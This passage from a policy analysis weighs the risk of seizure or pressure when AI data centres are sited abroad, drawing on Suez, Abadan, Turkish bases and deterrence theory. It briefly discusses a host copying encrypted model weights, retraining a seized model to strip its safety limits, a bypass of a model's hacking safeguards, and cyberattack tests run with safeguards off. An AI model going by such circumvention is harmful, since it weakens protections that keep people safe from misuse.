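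The recovery also didn't last. In 1973 the Shah made Iran's national oil company the full operator and reduced the foreign companies to buyers. After the 1979 revolution the new government seized what the companies still had in Iran and expelled their staff.

### Suez, 1956 to 1958

The Suez Canal Company had its head office in Paris, and the British government owned 44% of its shares. Its right to run the canal was due to expire in 1968, when Egypt would have received the canal anyway. In July 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam. A week later President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company and said that its tolls would pay for the dam.

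The decree, reproduced in CVCE's *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956), promised shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange, but only after Egypt had taken delivery of all the company's property, including property abroad that Egypt could not reach. It also froze the company's assets and forbade its staff to leave their jobs without permission, under threat of prison and the loss of their pensions. An owner that plans to protect itself by withdrawing its engineers should expect a similar order.

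Egypt did let the pilots go, and 93 of them walked out on a Friday night in mid-September. Only 33 of the 65 who stayed had experience of the canal, according to Time's *Nasser Reacts*. Over the next week, they and the new pilots still took 301 ships through, according to Time's *Under New Management*, although some French and British ships went round Africa instead. British Movietone News' *Canal Zone* (1956) shows the first Soviet pilots arriving almost at once.

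Egypt succeeded where Iran had failed, mainly because a canal depends less on outsiders than an oil industry does. Egypt had to find dozens of skilled people, and most of the canal's customers had no good alternative. Iran needed engineers, tankers and foreign buyers, and its buyers could get oil from Kuwait. The Soviet Union, the rival of the states that had lost the canal, was also willing to replace the experts who left Egypt.

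Britain, France and Israel tried to recover control by force. Israel invaded on 29 October, and British and French forces attacked two days later. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) describes how holders of sterling then sold it, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars to keep the exchange rate at $2.80. Britain wanted to hold at least $2 billion in reserve, because a lower level might lead traders to expect a devaluation.

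By late November the reserves were below that level, and the government would have to admit it on 4 December. Britain had accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, but the United States refused to support a loan until it complied with a United Nations resolution to leave Egypt. On 3 December Britain announced that it would leave, and the American Treasury Secretary immediately backed $1.3 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Britain drew $561 million at once and could draw the rest if needed.

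Egypt kept the canal. The ships it had sunk there closed the canal for five months, and Imperial War Museums notes that Britain rationed petrol from December 1956 to May 1957. The attack therefore caused the supply interruption that Britain had feared nationalisation would cause.

In April 1958 the shareholders' representatives accepted 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, or about £29 million, in an agreement that the World Bank helped to negotiate (Hansard, 1958). The company kept its assets outside Egypt and the 5.3 million Egyptian pounds in tolls it had collected in Paris and London after the seizure. Egypt would pay the rest in six interest-free instalments from 1959 to 1964. The British government thought this better than the 1956 decree, particularly because the company kept its profitable foreign assets.

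The military operation cost Britain about as much as the shareholders received in cash. Hansard (1957) records a direct cost of £35 million to £40 million, but Hansard (1959) puts the net extra spending of the armed services at about £25 million. If Britain received 44% of the cash, its share was about £13 million, or about half the £25 million estimate. Egypt also nationalised other British private property after the invasion, and early in 1959 it agreed to pay £27.5 million for that property, according to Hansard (1959).

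| | Abadan | Suez |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner lost | Three years of Iranian oil and sole control of it | The canal and twelve years of tolls |
| What it recovered | 40% of the new group, £214 million over many years and £25 million from Iran | About £29 million, plus its assets outside Egypt |
| What the sponsors spent | At least $1 million allocated by the CIA, besides the cost of the boycott | £25 million to £40 million on the invasion, and an IMF loan |
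| Time to a settlement | About three and a half years | 21 months |

### Western aircraft kept in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines, which were flying more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft worth around $10 billion. On 10 March, Russia barred the aircraft from leaving the country, and it soon allowed the airlines to put them on the Russian register. The owners recovered a few that were abroad.

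An aircraft can leave a country in hours, but these owners still lost most of theirs. Sanctions imposed by their own governments forced them to cancel the leases, which gave Russia a motive and an excuse to keep the aircraft. A sponsor that orders its companies to shut down a data centre quickly could provoke a seizure in the same way.

The owners then had to sue their insurers. AerCap, the largest leasing company, initially claimed about $3.5 billion. In June 2025 the High Court in London held that the owners had lost their aircraft when Russia banned the exports, and that their war insurance covered the loss. AerCap won about $1 billion, much less than it had sought, because its war cover had a lower limit than its ordinary cover. It had also received $645 million in a 2023 settlement for 17 aircraft and five engines leased to Aeroflot. So the insurance was valuable, but it paid only part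 of the loss, and the court award came three years after the export ban.

Boeing and Airbus stopped sending parts and technical help to Russian airlines in March 2022. The airlines responded by stripping some aircraft to repair others and importing parts through third countries. Most of the fleet was still flying years later, although safety and reliability are hard to judge from outside.

### Nexperia and a friendly host

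Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister took power over Nexperia's main decisions under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had invoked before. He feared that the company's Chinese chief executive would move production and know-how out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent manager.

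Wingtech lost control but remained the legal owner, so this was not expropriation in the strict sense. It happened in a country with independent courts and a long record of welcoming foreign investors. The Netherlands and China are not allies, so the case is weaker evidence of how a host would treat an American company. But the Dutch law protects supplies of essential goods, regardless of who owns the supplier. A European government could use a similar law to keep a foreign data centre running if hospitals or banks depended on it.

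China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70% of the company's products. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after he issued it, though the court's measures stayed in force. China won this partial reversal much faster than Britain did at Abadan because it controlled a stage of production that the Dutch could not quickly replace. The United States has similar control over a data centre that needs new American chips.

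### Running seized chips

A host that took over a finished 200 MW site with about 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would already control the electricity, water and roads. It would also have more skilled local workers than Iran had in 1951. G42, for example, employs engineers who run data centres, and a host could hire others.

Some chips would break. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips and reported in 2024 that faults in the chips or their memory had interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. If every fault destroyed a chip and the host had no spares, 48,000 of the 70,000 would still work after four years. Engineers can clear many such faults by restarting the machine, and if only half of all faults destroyed a chip, about 58,000 would survive. The host could also take parts from broken machines, as Russian airlines did.

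These estimates leave out the cooling pumps, network switches and power equipment, whose failure can stop many chips at once. They still suggest that wear alone would not make the site useless soon. Age would be a bigger problem, because a four-year-old chip does far less work per unit of electricity than a new one.

Software support is also a weaker restraint than it seems. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that running Nvidia's AI tools commercially requires a licence starting at $4,500 per chip per year, or $315 million a year for 70,000 chips. A host that seized the chips would presumably stop paying. It would lose updates and technical help, but installed programs would keep working, and NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building AI models, is open source.

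The same paper's comparison with oil points to a longer-term weakness for a host that seizes a project. Oil-producing states that nationalised their industries still depended on foreign experts, because their workers had mostly learned to operate particular foreign machines while research and engineering stayed abroad. Similarly, a host that can run Nvidia's equipment may still be unable to design a replacement. It would do better than Iran did in the first years after a seizure, but might do worse after that.

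### Turning the site off from a distance

The owner could try to disable the site remotely. An American cloud company can lock accounts, cancel passwords and delete decryption keys. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services in 2025. That worked because the unit was using Microsoft's computers. But a host that holds the building can disconnect the site from the internet, erase the machines and install other software. Remote shutdown would therefore protect the owner's data better than the hardware.

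An off switch built into the chip would be harder to get round. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no such switch, but a manufacturer could in principle design a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a coded permission from home. Hackers could try to use the same mechanism to shut down the sponsor's own data centres, and a host paying billions of dollars for a site may refuse chips that a foreign government can turn off.

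Sponsors could also plan to destroy the expensive equipment, but staff on the site would have to do it in view of the host's police. At Suez, Egypt threatened staff with prison just for leaving. Such a plan could put employees in serious danger and might fail when the sponsor needs it.

### Keeping seized weights

Weights don't wear out, and a host with a readable copy and enough chips could keep running the model. It could also retrain the copy to remove the developer's safety limits, or give it to a rival in return for engineers and equipment.

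Encryption can protect the model if the sponsor keeps the keys in its own country. The site then needs the sponsor's permission each time it loads the model, and the sponsor can refuse as soon as trouble starts. But the chips must decrypt the model to run it, and in 2025 security researchers with physical access to the machines defeated some of the hardware protections for data in use. The host would have the same access, and might copy the model secretly before announcing the seizure.

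A stolen model is valuable to the host only to the extent that it is better than models anyone can download for free, and that advantage may disappear within a year or two. If a sponsor keeps its best model secret because it is dangerous, the loss would be much greater than the model's commercial value suggests.

Compensation would also be harder to settle, because a model that its owner has never sold has no market price. Egypt could value the canal company by its share price on the Paris stock exchange, and the oil companies could pay AIOC by the barrel.

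### Earning money from a seized data centre

A refinery earns money only if foreigners buy its products, and a data centre may also depend on foreign customers for much of its income. At the Carnegie model's opening rent, 70,000 chips in use 70% of the time would bring in about $4.3 billion a year. Few foreign companies would send their data to a seized site, particularly if the United States threatened to punish them. They could move to another country's data centres, as Iran's customers moved to Kuwait.

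A host that wanted the chips for its own army, government or researchers could use them without foreign customers. In that respect the data centre is more like the canal, which kept working with a few new pilots.

| Seized property | What the host needs to use it | Who can withhold it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | Engineers, tankers and foreign buyers | Western governments and oil companies | Output collapses, as at Abadan |
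| Canal | Pilots | The owner's staff, if nobody replaces them | Traffic continues, as at Suez |
| Aircraft | Parts and technical help | The manufacturers | Years of use with improvised repairs, as in Russia |
| AI chips | Engineers, parts and eventually new chips | American suppliers | Several years of declining use |
| Model weights | A readable copy and enough chips | The owner, until the host can read them | Indefinite use of an ageing model |

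A slow settlement is also worth less to the owner when the seized property is chips. If a dispute over a new site lasted three years, as the one at Abadan did, the owner would get back chips with about one year of normal use left. Most of the income they could earn would already be gone, because rents are highest when chips are new. The owner would therefore need money more than the return of its property. A host that thinks ahead has a similar problem, because by seizing one generation of chips it would lose access to several later ones.

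### Signs that raise or lower the risk

A sponsor can estimate how low the risk of seizure must be for the move to make sense. In the Carnegie model's default case, the UAE site is worth $350 million more than an American one that opens on time. If a seizure cost the owner the site's whole value of $10.35 billion, a 3.4% chance of seizure over the twelve years, or about 0.3% a year, would cancel that advantage. Against an American site that opens a year late, the threshold is 8.6%, or about 0.75% a year. If the owner expected to recover half its loss, both twelve-year thresholds would double.

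These thresholds are approximate because the owner's loss depends on when the seizure happens and who paid for the project. An early seizure would cost the owner its construction money as well as its future profits, while a late one would cost much less. The owner would also lose less if the host had paid for the building and the chips. Planners can't estimate the probability of seizure from a handful of famous cases, because they also need to know how many governments left foreign property alone.

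The records of the two Gulf hosts are fairly reassuring. In the 1970s Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco in stages, and Abu Dhabi took 60% of its main oil operations and left its foreign partners with the rest. Both governments changed the bargain, as Vernon would have predicted, but did so by negotiation. Their rulers have also been in power for decades, but a revolution like Iran's would make their record a poor guide.

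The risk rises when the host believes that a neighbour has better terms, as Iran did after the Saudi agreement. It also rises if the sponsor abruptly withdraws something it had offered. Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal a week after losing the money for his dam. The nearest equivalent in Abu Dhabi might be a refusal to renew G42's exemption from chip licences, though the UAE could respond with pressure well short of seizure. War or sanctions between sponsor and host are a much stronger warning, because they remove most of what the host would lose by seizing assets, as they did in Russia.

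Seizure is more attractive to a host if a rival of the sponsor can supply replacement staff and equipment. China could send engineers to the Gulf more easily than the Soviet Union sent pilots to Egypt, but Huawei makes too few AI chips to replace a large American supply. This restraint would weaken if Chinese production grew, so a sponsor should review it every year rather than rely on its assessment at signing.

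The risk of seizure is lower when the host owns property abroad that the sponsor can reach. Britain still held blocked Egyptian funds during the compensation talks, and the 1958 agreement allowed Egypt to use them to pay its instalments early. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American courts or sanctions could reach whatever part of that it has already invested. A sponsor of Britain's size might not be able to apply that pressure against a host with powerful friends, because its own ally could stop it, as the United States stopped Britain in 1956.

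The risk of seizure also depends on how well the owner can manage without the site. AIOC could wait three years because it had oil in Kuwait and Iraq. If a company can quickly move its customers to data centres at home, the host has less to gain from holding the site, and the company can refuse a bad settlement. A company whose only large training cluster is abroad would have to accept almost any terms or stop work on its next model.

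## Estimating the host's leverage short of seizure

Host leverage is the power to win concessions from a data centre's owner by threatening to restrict or stop the project without seizing it. The host might threaten to cut off electricity or withhold a permit. It loses less this way than by expropriating the data centre, because it can restore the electricity or issue the permit as soon as it gets what it wants.

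No host government is publicly known to have used leverage short of seizure against a large AI site. The best evidence comes from foreign military bases, where hosts have often blocked a particular use of a base at short notice but have had less success in winning wider concessions. The sponsor's strongest reply, withholding new chips, may take months or years to hurt the host.

### Power cuts, permits and taxes

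A power cut costs a site's owner far more than it costs the host. At the rents Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a 200 MW site with 70,000 chips earns about $82 million a week. At their US electricity price, the host's utility would lose about $2.5 million a week in sales during a cut, or 3% of that amount.

If Abu Dhabi cut the power, part of the loss would fall on G42, so the government has a reason to keep it on. Data centres usually store a day or two of fuel for their backup generators, which is enough for a grid fault but not for a dispute with the host. A gas plant on the site would avoid reliance on the grid, but the host could still cut off the gas.

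Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list skilled workers and water, which the newest racks of chips need for liquid cooling, among the inputs a state can target to hold back another state's AI. They have an adversary in mind, but a host controls the water supply and decides which foreign engineers get visas. Their model has no data behind it yet, so it can't show which input matters most.

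Permits and visas are convenient tools for the host because a refusal can look like ordinary bureaucracy. The host can also use them in an unrelated dispute. After Canada refused to give Emirati airlines more landing rights in 2010, the UAE made the Canadian military leave Camp Mirage, its supply base near Dubai for the war in Afghanistan, and began requiring visas from Canadian visitors.

A host can tax away the gain that brought the project abroad. In the Carnegie model, a 2% tax on a UAE site's revenue would cancel its whole lead over an American site. A host can also end a tax holiday early.

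### Court orders and limits on use

Brookings warns that a host government may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always match American interests. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

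A court in the host country might order an operator to hand over a model's weights as evidence while the sponsor's export rules forbid giving them to foreigners. Keeping the decryption keys in the sponsor's country reduces what the operator can hand over, but the host can still fine the operator or arrest its local staff for refusing.

A host may also let the site run but forbid certain work, and it would have a strong reason to do so in a war. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted Amazon's site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A host that feared a similar attack could allow commercial work but ban work for the sponsor's armed forces.

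### Three disputes over American bases in Turkey

A foreign military base resembles a relocated data centre because the sponsor runs it, the host provides the land and utilities, and the sponsor can't move the buildings. Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States, has restricted the use of its territory in several disputes, for quite different reasons.

The US Congress banned arms sales to Turkey from February 1975 because Turkey had used American weapons to invade Cyprus in 1974. In July Turkey cancelled its defence agreement with the United States and took control of the American installations, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. It kept Incirlik air base open, but only for NATO work. Congress relaxed the ban within months and ended it in 1978, after which Turkey let the installations reopen.

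Both governments tried to use leverage, and neither got a quick result. The ban did not bring Turkish troops home from Cyprus, and it led the United States to lose intelligence that it could not easily replace. Closing the posts probably helped Turkey get the ban lifted, but that took three years.

In 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 soldiers through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and offered billions of dollars in grants and loans. The Turkish government agreed. On 1 March parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but with 19 abstentions the motion fell three votes short of the required majority of those present. The Americans invaded from Kuwait less than three weeks later. A sponsor with only the ministers' support could be blocked in the same way when the next phase of a data centre needs a vote or a planning decision.

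In July 2016, after a failed military coup, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base and closed the airspace around it. American aircraft were using the base to bomb Islamic State, but the authorities suspected that the plotters had used it too, and they arrested its Turkish commander. American flights resumed within days, and the base ran on generators for about a week. Turkey doesn't seem to have wanted a concession. A domestic crisis in the host country can therefore disrupt a site's operations even when the host has good relations with the sponsor.

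### When hosts press and when they hold back

In *Base Politics* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Cooley compares American bases in several countries, including Turkey, Spain, the Philippines and Japan. He explains disputes over the bases by how much the host's rulers depend on the sponsor and whether the host's institutions make its agreements credible.

Rulers who need the sponsor's money or protection tend to leave the agreement alone. So do established democracies, where courts and parliaments treat it as binding whichever party governs. Hosts are most likely to reopen the terms while they are becoming democracies, because politicians can win support by attacking a deal that a dictator signed. In 1991, five years after the dictator Ferdinand Marcos fell, the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty for American bases there. An autocrat who stops needing the sponsor can also end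 a deal quickly. Uzbekistan evicted American forces in 2005, after Washington criticised the killing of protesters in Andijan.

On this theory, the Gulf monarchies would press their demands quietly and give way when their own defence is at stake. An agreement with them would be safest while the present rulers remain in power and feel that they need the United States. Unlike a base, a data centre provides computing that the host can use and earn money from, which gives even an independent-minded ruler a reason to keep it open.

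### Gulf bases in the 2026 war

Annahar's *UAE and Saudi will not allow Trump to use airspace* (2026) reports that in late January, before the war, the two countries publicly ruled out the use of their airspace for strikes on Iran. This restriction did not protect them. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) reports that Iran struck bases in five Gulf countries within 48 hours of the first American attacks, while the hosts insisted that nobody was using their territory for the operation.

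After repeated attacks, Saudi Arabia agreed in March to let American forces use King Fahd air base (Kurdistan24's *Saudi Arabia Allows U.S. Use of King Fahd Air Base Amid Tensions*). It used its leverage more directly in May, when it barred American aircraft from its airspace and from Prince Sultan Airbase. President Trump had surprised Gulf allies on 3 May by announcing Project Freedom, an operation to help ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed.

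Kuwait also cut off US access, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access*. A call between Trump and the Saudi crown prince did not settle the matter, and Trump paused the operation to regain access, according to an NBC report relayed by Dawn. The pause came within about 36 hours of the launch (bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026)).

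According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, Riyadh backed down after the White House threatened to withhold the interceptors that Saudi Arabia needed against Iranian missiles and drones. This account gives the United States more credit for the return of access than the other does, but in both of them Saudi Arabia had already got the operation stopped. American officials also said they were considering moving some forces to countries that had helped more, so Saudi Arabia may yet lose some of the American forces it hosts because of its refusal.

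The UAE's position is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US* reports that by mid-May it had joined Saudi Arabia in refusing to allow strikes on Iran from its territory, and that Trump had postponed an attack at the request of Gulf allies. But the UAE had itself bombed Iran earlier in the war. It may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to control which attacks came from its soil.

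The pattern fits Cooley's theory fairly well, except that Saudi Arabia refused so publicly. Its fear of Iranian retaliation explains why it risked refusing, and its dependence on American interceptors explains why it gave way. A sponsor should expect the same conflict over a data centre. The host is most likely to restrict military work during a crisis in which the sponsor's armed forces need it.

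### What the sponsor can withhold

A sponsor has several ways to answer pressure, and they differ in how quickly the host would notice.

| What the sponsor withholds | When the host feels it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models | Within hours | The developer, which loses customers |
| Software updates and technical help | Over months | The supplier, which loses fees |
| New chips | Soon on a growing site, or after as long as four years on a finished one | The chipmaker, which loses sales |
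| Interceptors and other arms | At once, if the host is under attack | The sponsor's own people and property in the host country |

The threat to withhold chips is probably strongest now, while nearly all of the Abu Dhabi campus still needs them. It will weaken as the campus fills, although the owner must still replace old chips. The United States also has a convenient date for bargaining in April 2027, when the licence exemption for G42 and Core42 expires.

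Even an exempt company can lose its supply. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that a foreign company could be added to the Entity List if it trained an AI model for a Chinese company that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

The United States may find it harder to repeat its threat to withhold interceptors. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* reports that the war has used up an estimated half to two-thirds of the American stock of some interceptors, which could take at least five years to replace. The shortage makes the threat more believable, because the United States has other uses for them, but it also makes a promise to supply them less believable, which gives the host less reason to give way.

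### Cutting off a model: Claude Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off an AI model almost immediately. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which cited American export-control laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

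The suspension was therefore an export-control measure. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls it the first known American use of these powers against a particular advanced model. Woodward and Rogoyski say it stretched existing practice, because the United States had generally not treated remote use of American software as an export.

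The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and the response excessive.

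On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls.

The episode shows that the legal power exists and takes effect quickly. It is weaker evidence that the power would make a host give way, because Washington was not seeking a concession from any foreign government. It also did significant harm at home. A measure aimed at one host would presumably be narrower, since a developer can identify a government customer or a particular data centre more easily than the nationality of every user.

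The measure would also be weaker against a site that already holds a copy of the model. A sponsor can cut off access more reliably if it keeps its best model at home and lets the foreign site use it over the internet, though the site would get slower answers.

### Dependence as hosts see it

Hosts have reason to think that they depend on the state producing the models more than it depends on them. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, whether or not the user is an ally. The June order at first made no exception for allies, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be cut off overnight. The UAE provides land, power and money for American AI, but American companies design the chips and the best models.

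The war has also given Gulf states a grievance about security. DW's *Iran War* (2026) reported in March that they were asking whether American bases had made them safer or turned them into targets. By August some had begun to debate whether large American installations were still worth hosting. "Trump started this war," one Gulf official said, "and we are paying the price" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report).

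A host in this position tends to look for substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because Washington might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access to AI, run models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a reserve.

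Open-weight models give the host a useful fallback, but they do not yet match the leading American models. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with the leading American models on a simulated attack against a company's network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. A host cut off by its sponsor would still lose something important, but if open models keep catching up, it would lose less than it would have a year or two earlier.

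Each time the sponsor threatens to withhold models or chips, it gives hosts a reason to pay for alternatives, including Chinese ones, which can reduce its own leverage. A narrow restriction with a stated reason would probably reduce that leverage less than the June order did.

### How hard it would be to leave

Brookings argues that if much of the American AI industry came to rely on data centres abroad, host states could use that reliance in diplomatic disputes, and it could become difficult to undo because moving the work home would be expensive. It compares this with the dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, although it thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated.

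Dependence on that scale looks distant given where compute is now. Epoch AI estimates that only 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If American companies run 48% of that, matching their share of investment value in Richardson and colleagues' project review, they have about 9% of the world's compute abroad, or roughly a ninth of their total. The review's own assumptions give 22%, or about 29% of all the compute the United States can reach. In both cases the compute abroad is spread over many countries, so no single host could stop more than a small part of it.

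Woodward and Rogoyski's figure that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind advanced AI doesn't settle how much leverage a host has, because it measures who controls the computing power, not where it is. Planned growth doesn't change the estimate much, since on Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, a completed Abu Dhabi campus would draw less than 5% of the power used by AI data centres worldwide.

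These totals can hide one company's serious dependence on the host. A finished Stargate UAE would have matched the largest training clusters of early 2026. A developer that trained its best model there could fall behind its competitors if the host cut the power, even though the effect on the United States as a whole would be small.

Brookings is right that such a developer would struggle to leave. It could ship the chips home if the host allowed it, but it would need a building with enough power to run them. At the Carnegie model's average speed, constructing one in the United States would take half the time an owner normally keeps its chips.

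Spare capacity elsewhere shortens the delay a host can cause. According to AGSI, ships went to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away, after Iranian strikes damaged the American naval base in Bahrain. A developer with free chips at home could copy its model there in hours and resume training. Few developers have spare chips while demand is so strong, so the sponsor would have to pay for them in advance.

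Dividing the work among several hosts also limits what any one of them can stop, but it means negotiating with more governments. Arab News' *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf* notes the same difficulty in plans to spread American forces over more bases. Dividing the work helps less with training than with inference, because an operator can move inference from one site to another.

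## Judging whether the host's protection deters an attack

A sponsor that accepts its host's demands must still judge whether a rival will attack the site. Moving abroad can reduce that danger by putting the site beyond the rival's reach, or under the protection of a state the rival fears. Defences that can stop an attack are more reliable than a threat to retaliate, and a data centre with few staff does little to make such a threat more believable.

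### What distance protects against

In 1942 Halban's laboratory in Montreal was safe from German bombers because they could not cross the Atlantic and return. Distance still protects a site from a rival whose weapons have limited range. Analysts generally estimate that Iran's missiles have a range of about 2,000 km, so they could reach any site in the Gulf states but none in Texas.

China and Russia have intercontinental missiles that can hit a data centre in either the home or the host country. Bombers can also reach distant targets by refuelling in the air. In June 2025, American B-2s flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites and were home after about 37 hours. Few other air forces could do this, so moving a project farther from an ordinary regional power gives it real protection from that country's aircraft, while moving it farther from the United States gives it very little.

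Greater distance also gives more warning. A ballistic missile covers 500 km in six or seven minutes, while an intercontinental one takes about half an hour to reach its target. The slow attack drones that Iran uses take nearly three hours to cover 500 km. Warning gives staff time to reach shelter and air-defence crews time to get ready, but not enough time to move a data centre.

A relocated site may give hackers more to attack, because engineers at home usually manage part of it over a long-distance connection. Insiders are also a problem, because the sponsor's security service can't investigate people abroad as freely as at home and has to rely on the host's police to catch a spy. Qatar, for example, arrested ten people on suspicion of spying for Iran in the first week of the 2026 war.

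### Extended deterrence and the Berlin garrison

If a rival can reach the site, the sponsor depends partly on the rival's fear of retaliation. Most governments will believe that a strong state would hit back after an attack on its own territory. Extended deterrence requires them to believe that it would do the same for an ally, at the risk of its own cities.

Treaties don't fully settle that doubt. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast point out in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its post-war alliances. The North Atlantic Treaty, for instance, lets each member decide what response is appropriate. France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 despite having a treaty with it.

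In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, used West Berlin to explain how a small force can deter an attack. The city lay deep inside communist East Germany, and the Soviet army could have overrun the roughly 12,000 Allied troops there, 7,000 of them American. Schelling asked what so few troops could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought an American president could explain away a treaty but not the deaths of thousands of American soldiers, and that the Soviet Union would know this and leave the city alone.

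A tripwire is a small force stationed abroad that is too weak to defend itself, but whose loss is meant to draw its owner into the fight. Tripwires appeal to governments because they are much cheaper than an army. A planner might hope that a data centre full of American chips and engineers would have the same effect.

### A simple condition for an attack

Suppose a rival strikes when its gain (G) is larger than the chance of retaliation (p) multiplied by the loss it would suffer from retaliation (L), or G > p × L. Here p is the rival's own estimate, which may differ from the actual chance that the defender would retaliate.

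As an invented example, suppose the rival would gain 10 from an attack and lose 20 from retaliation. It holds back only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

| Where the site is | Chance of retaliation | Expected cost to the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.9 | 18 | Rival holds back |
| Abroad, without the sponsor's troops | 0.4 | 8 | Rival strikes |
| Abroad, with the sponsor's troops | 0.6 | 12 | Rival holds back |

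In this example, the troops deter the strike only because they add 0.2 to the rival's estimate. If they added 0.05, the rival's expected loss would be 9 and it would still strike. Most research on tripwires is in effect about how much troops add to that estimate.

The attacker's gain matters just as much. A rival that expected the project to give its enemy lasting dominance, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, might value its destruction at 25. The threat of retaliation would not deter that rival even from attacking the site at home, where the rival's expected cost is only 18. Such threats therefore deter attacks on ordinary data centres better than attacks on the projects that a sponsor most wants to protect.

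If the rival sees a 0.3 chance that the host will also retaliate and inflict a loss of 5, that adds 1.5 to the 8 from the sponsor. The total of 9.5 is still too low to deter the attack. The UAE bombed Iran in 2026, so a Gulf host could plausibly retaliate, but a small state's retaliation would rarely decide by itself whether a rival attacks.

A small sponsor that moves its project to a powerful ally's soil is in a better position. The ally would be answering an attack on its own territory, so the 0.9 chance may apply whoever owns the chips. By contrast, when an American project moves to Abu Dhabi, the relevant chance moves from the row for home to one of the rows for abroad.

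Defences lower the rival's expected gain rather than raise its expected loss. If the rival expects a strike to succeed only 70% of the time, its expected gain falls from 10 to 7. That is less than the 8 it would expect to lose by attacking an unguarded site abroad, so it holds back even without the troops.

### What small forces have achieved

Reiter and Poast doubt that small forces do much to convince a rival that the defender will fight. The defender's leaders and voters may want revenge, but they also want to avoid a war with heavy losses, and leaders can calm the public as well as stir it up. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941 and killed 126 Americans. Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew from both.

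An attacker may also strike even when it expects the defender to come, if it can finish first. Political scientists call this a fait accompli, a quick conquest that leaves the defender with the harder job of reversing it. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. NATO would then have had to choose between accepting the loss and starting a much larger war.

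Archives opened since Schelling wrote have weakened the evidence from Berlin. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin. In 1961 the communist governments discussed closing the border and worried about how the West would react. The garrison therefore did not stop a planned invasion, but it may have made invading so unattractive that Soviet leaders ignored the option. The archives can't show whether it did, because Soviet leaders would have left no record of discussing an invasion in either case.

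Korea provides better evidence, because the size of the American force changed. When Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans thought only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained. In April 1950 Stalin agreed to an invasion, provided it was too quick for the Americans to respond.

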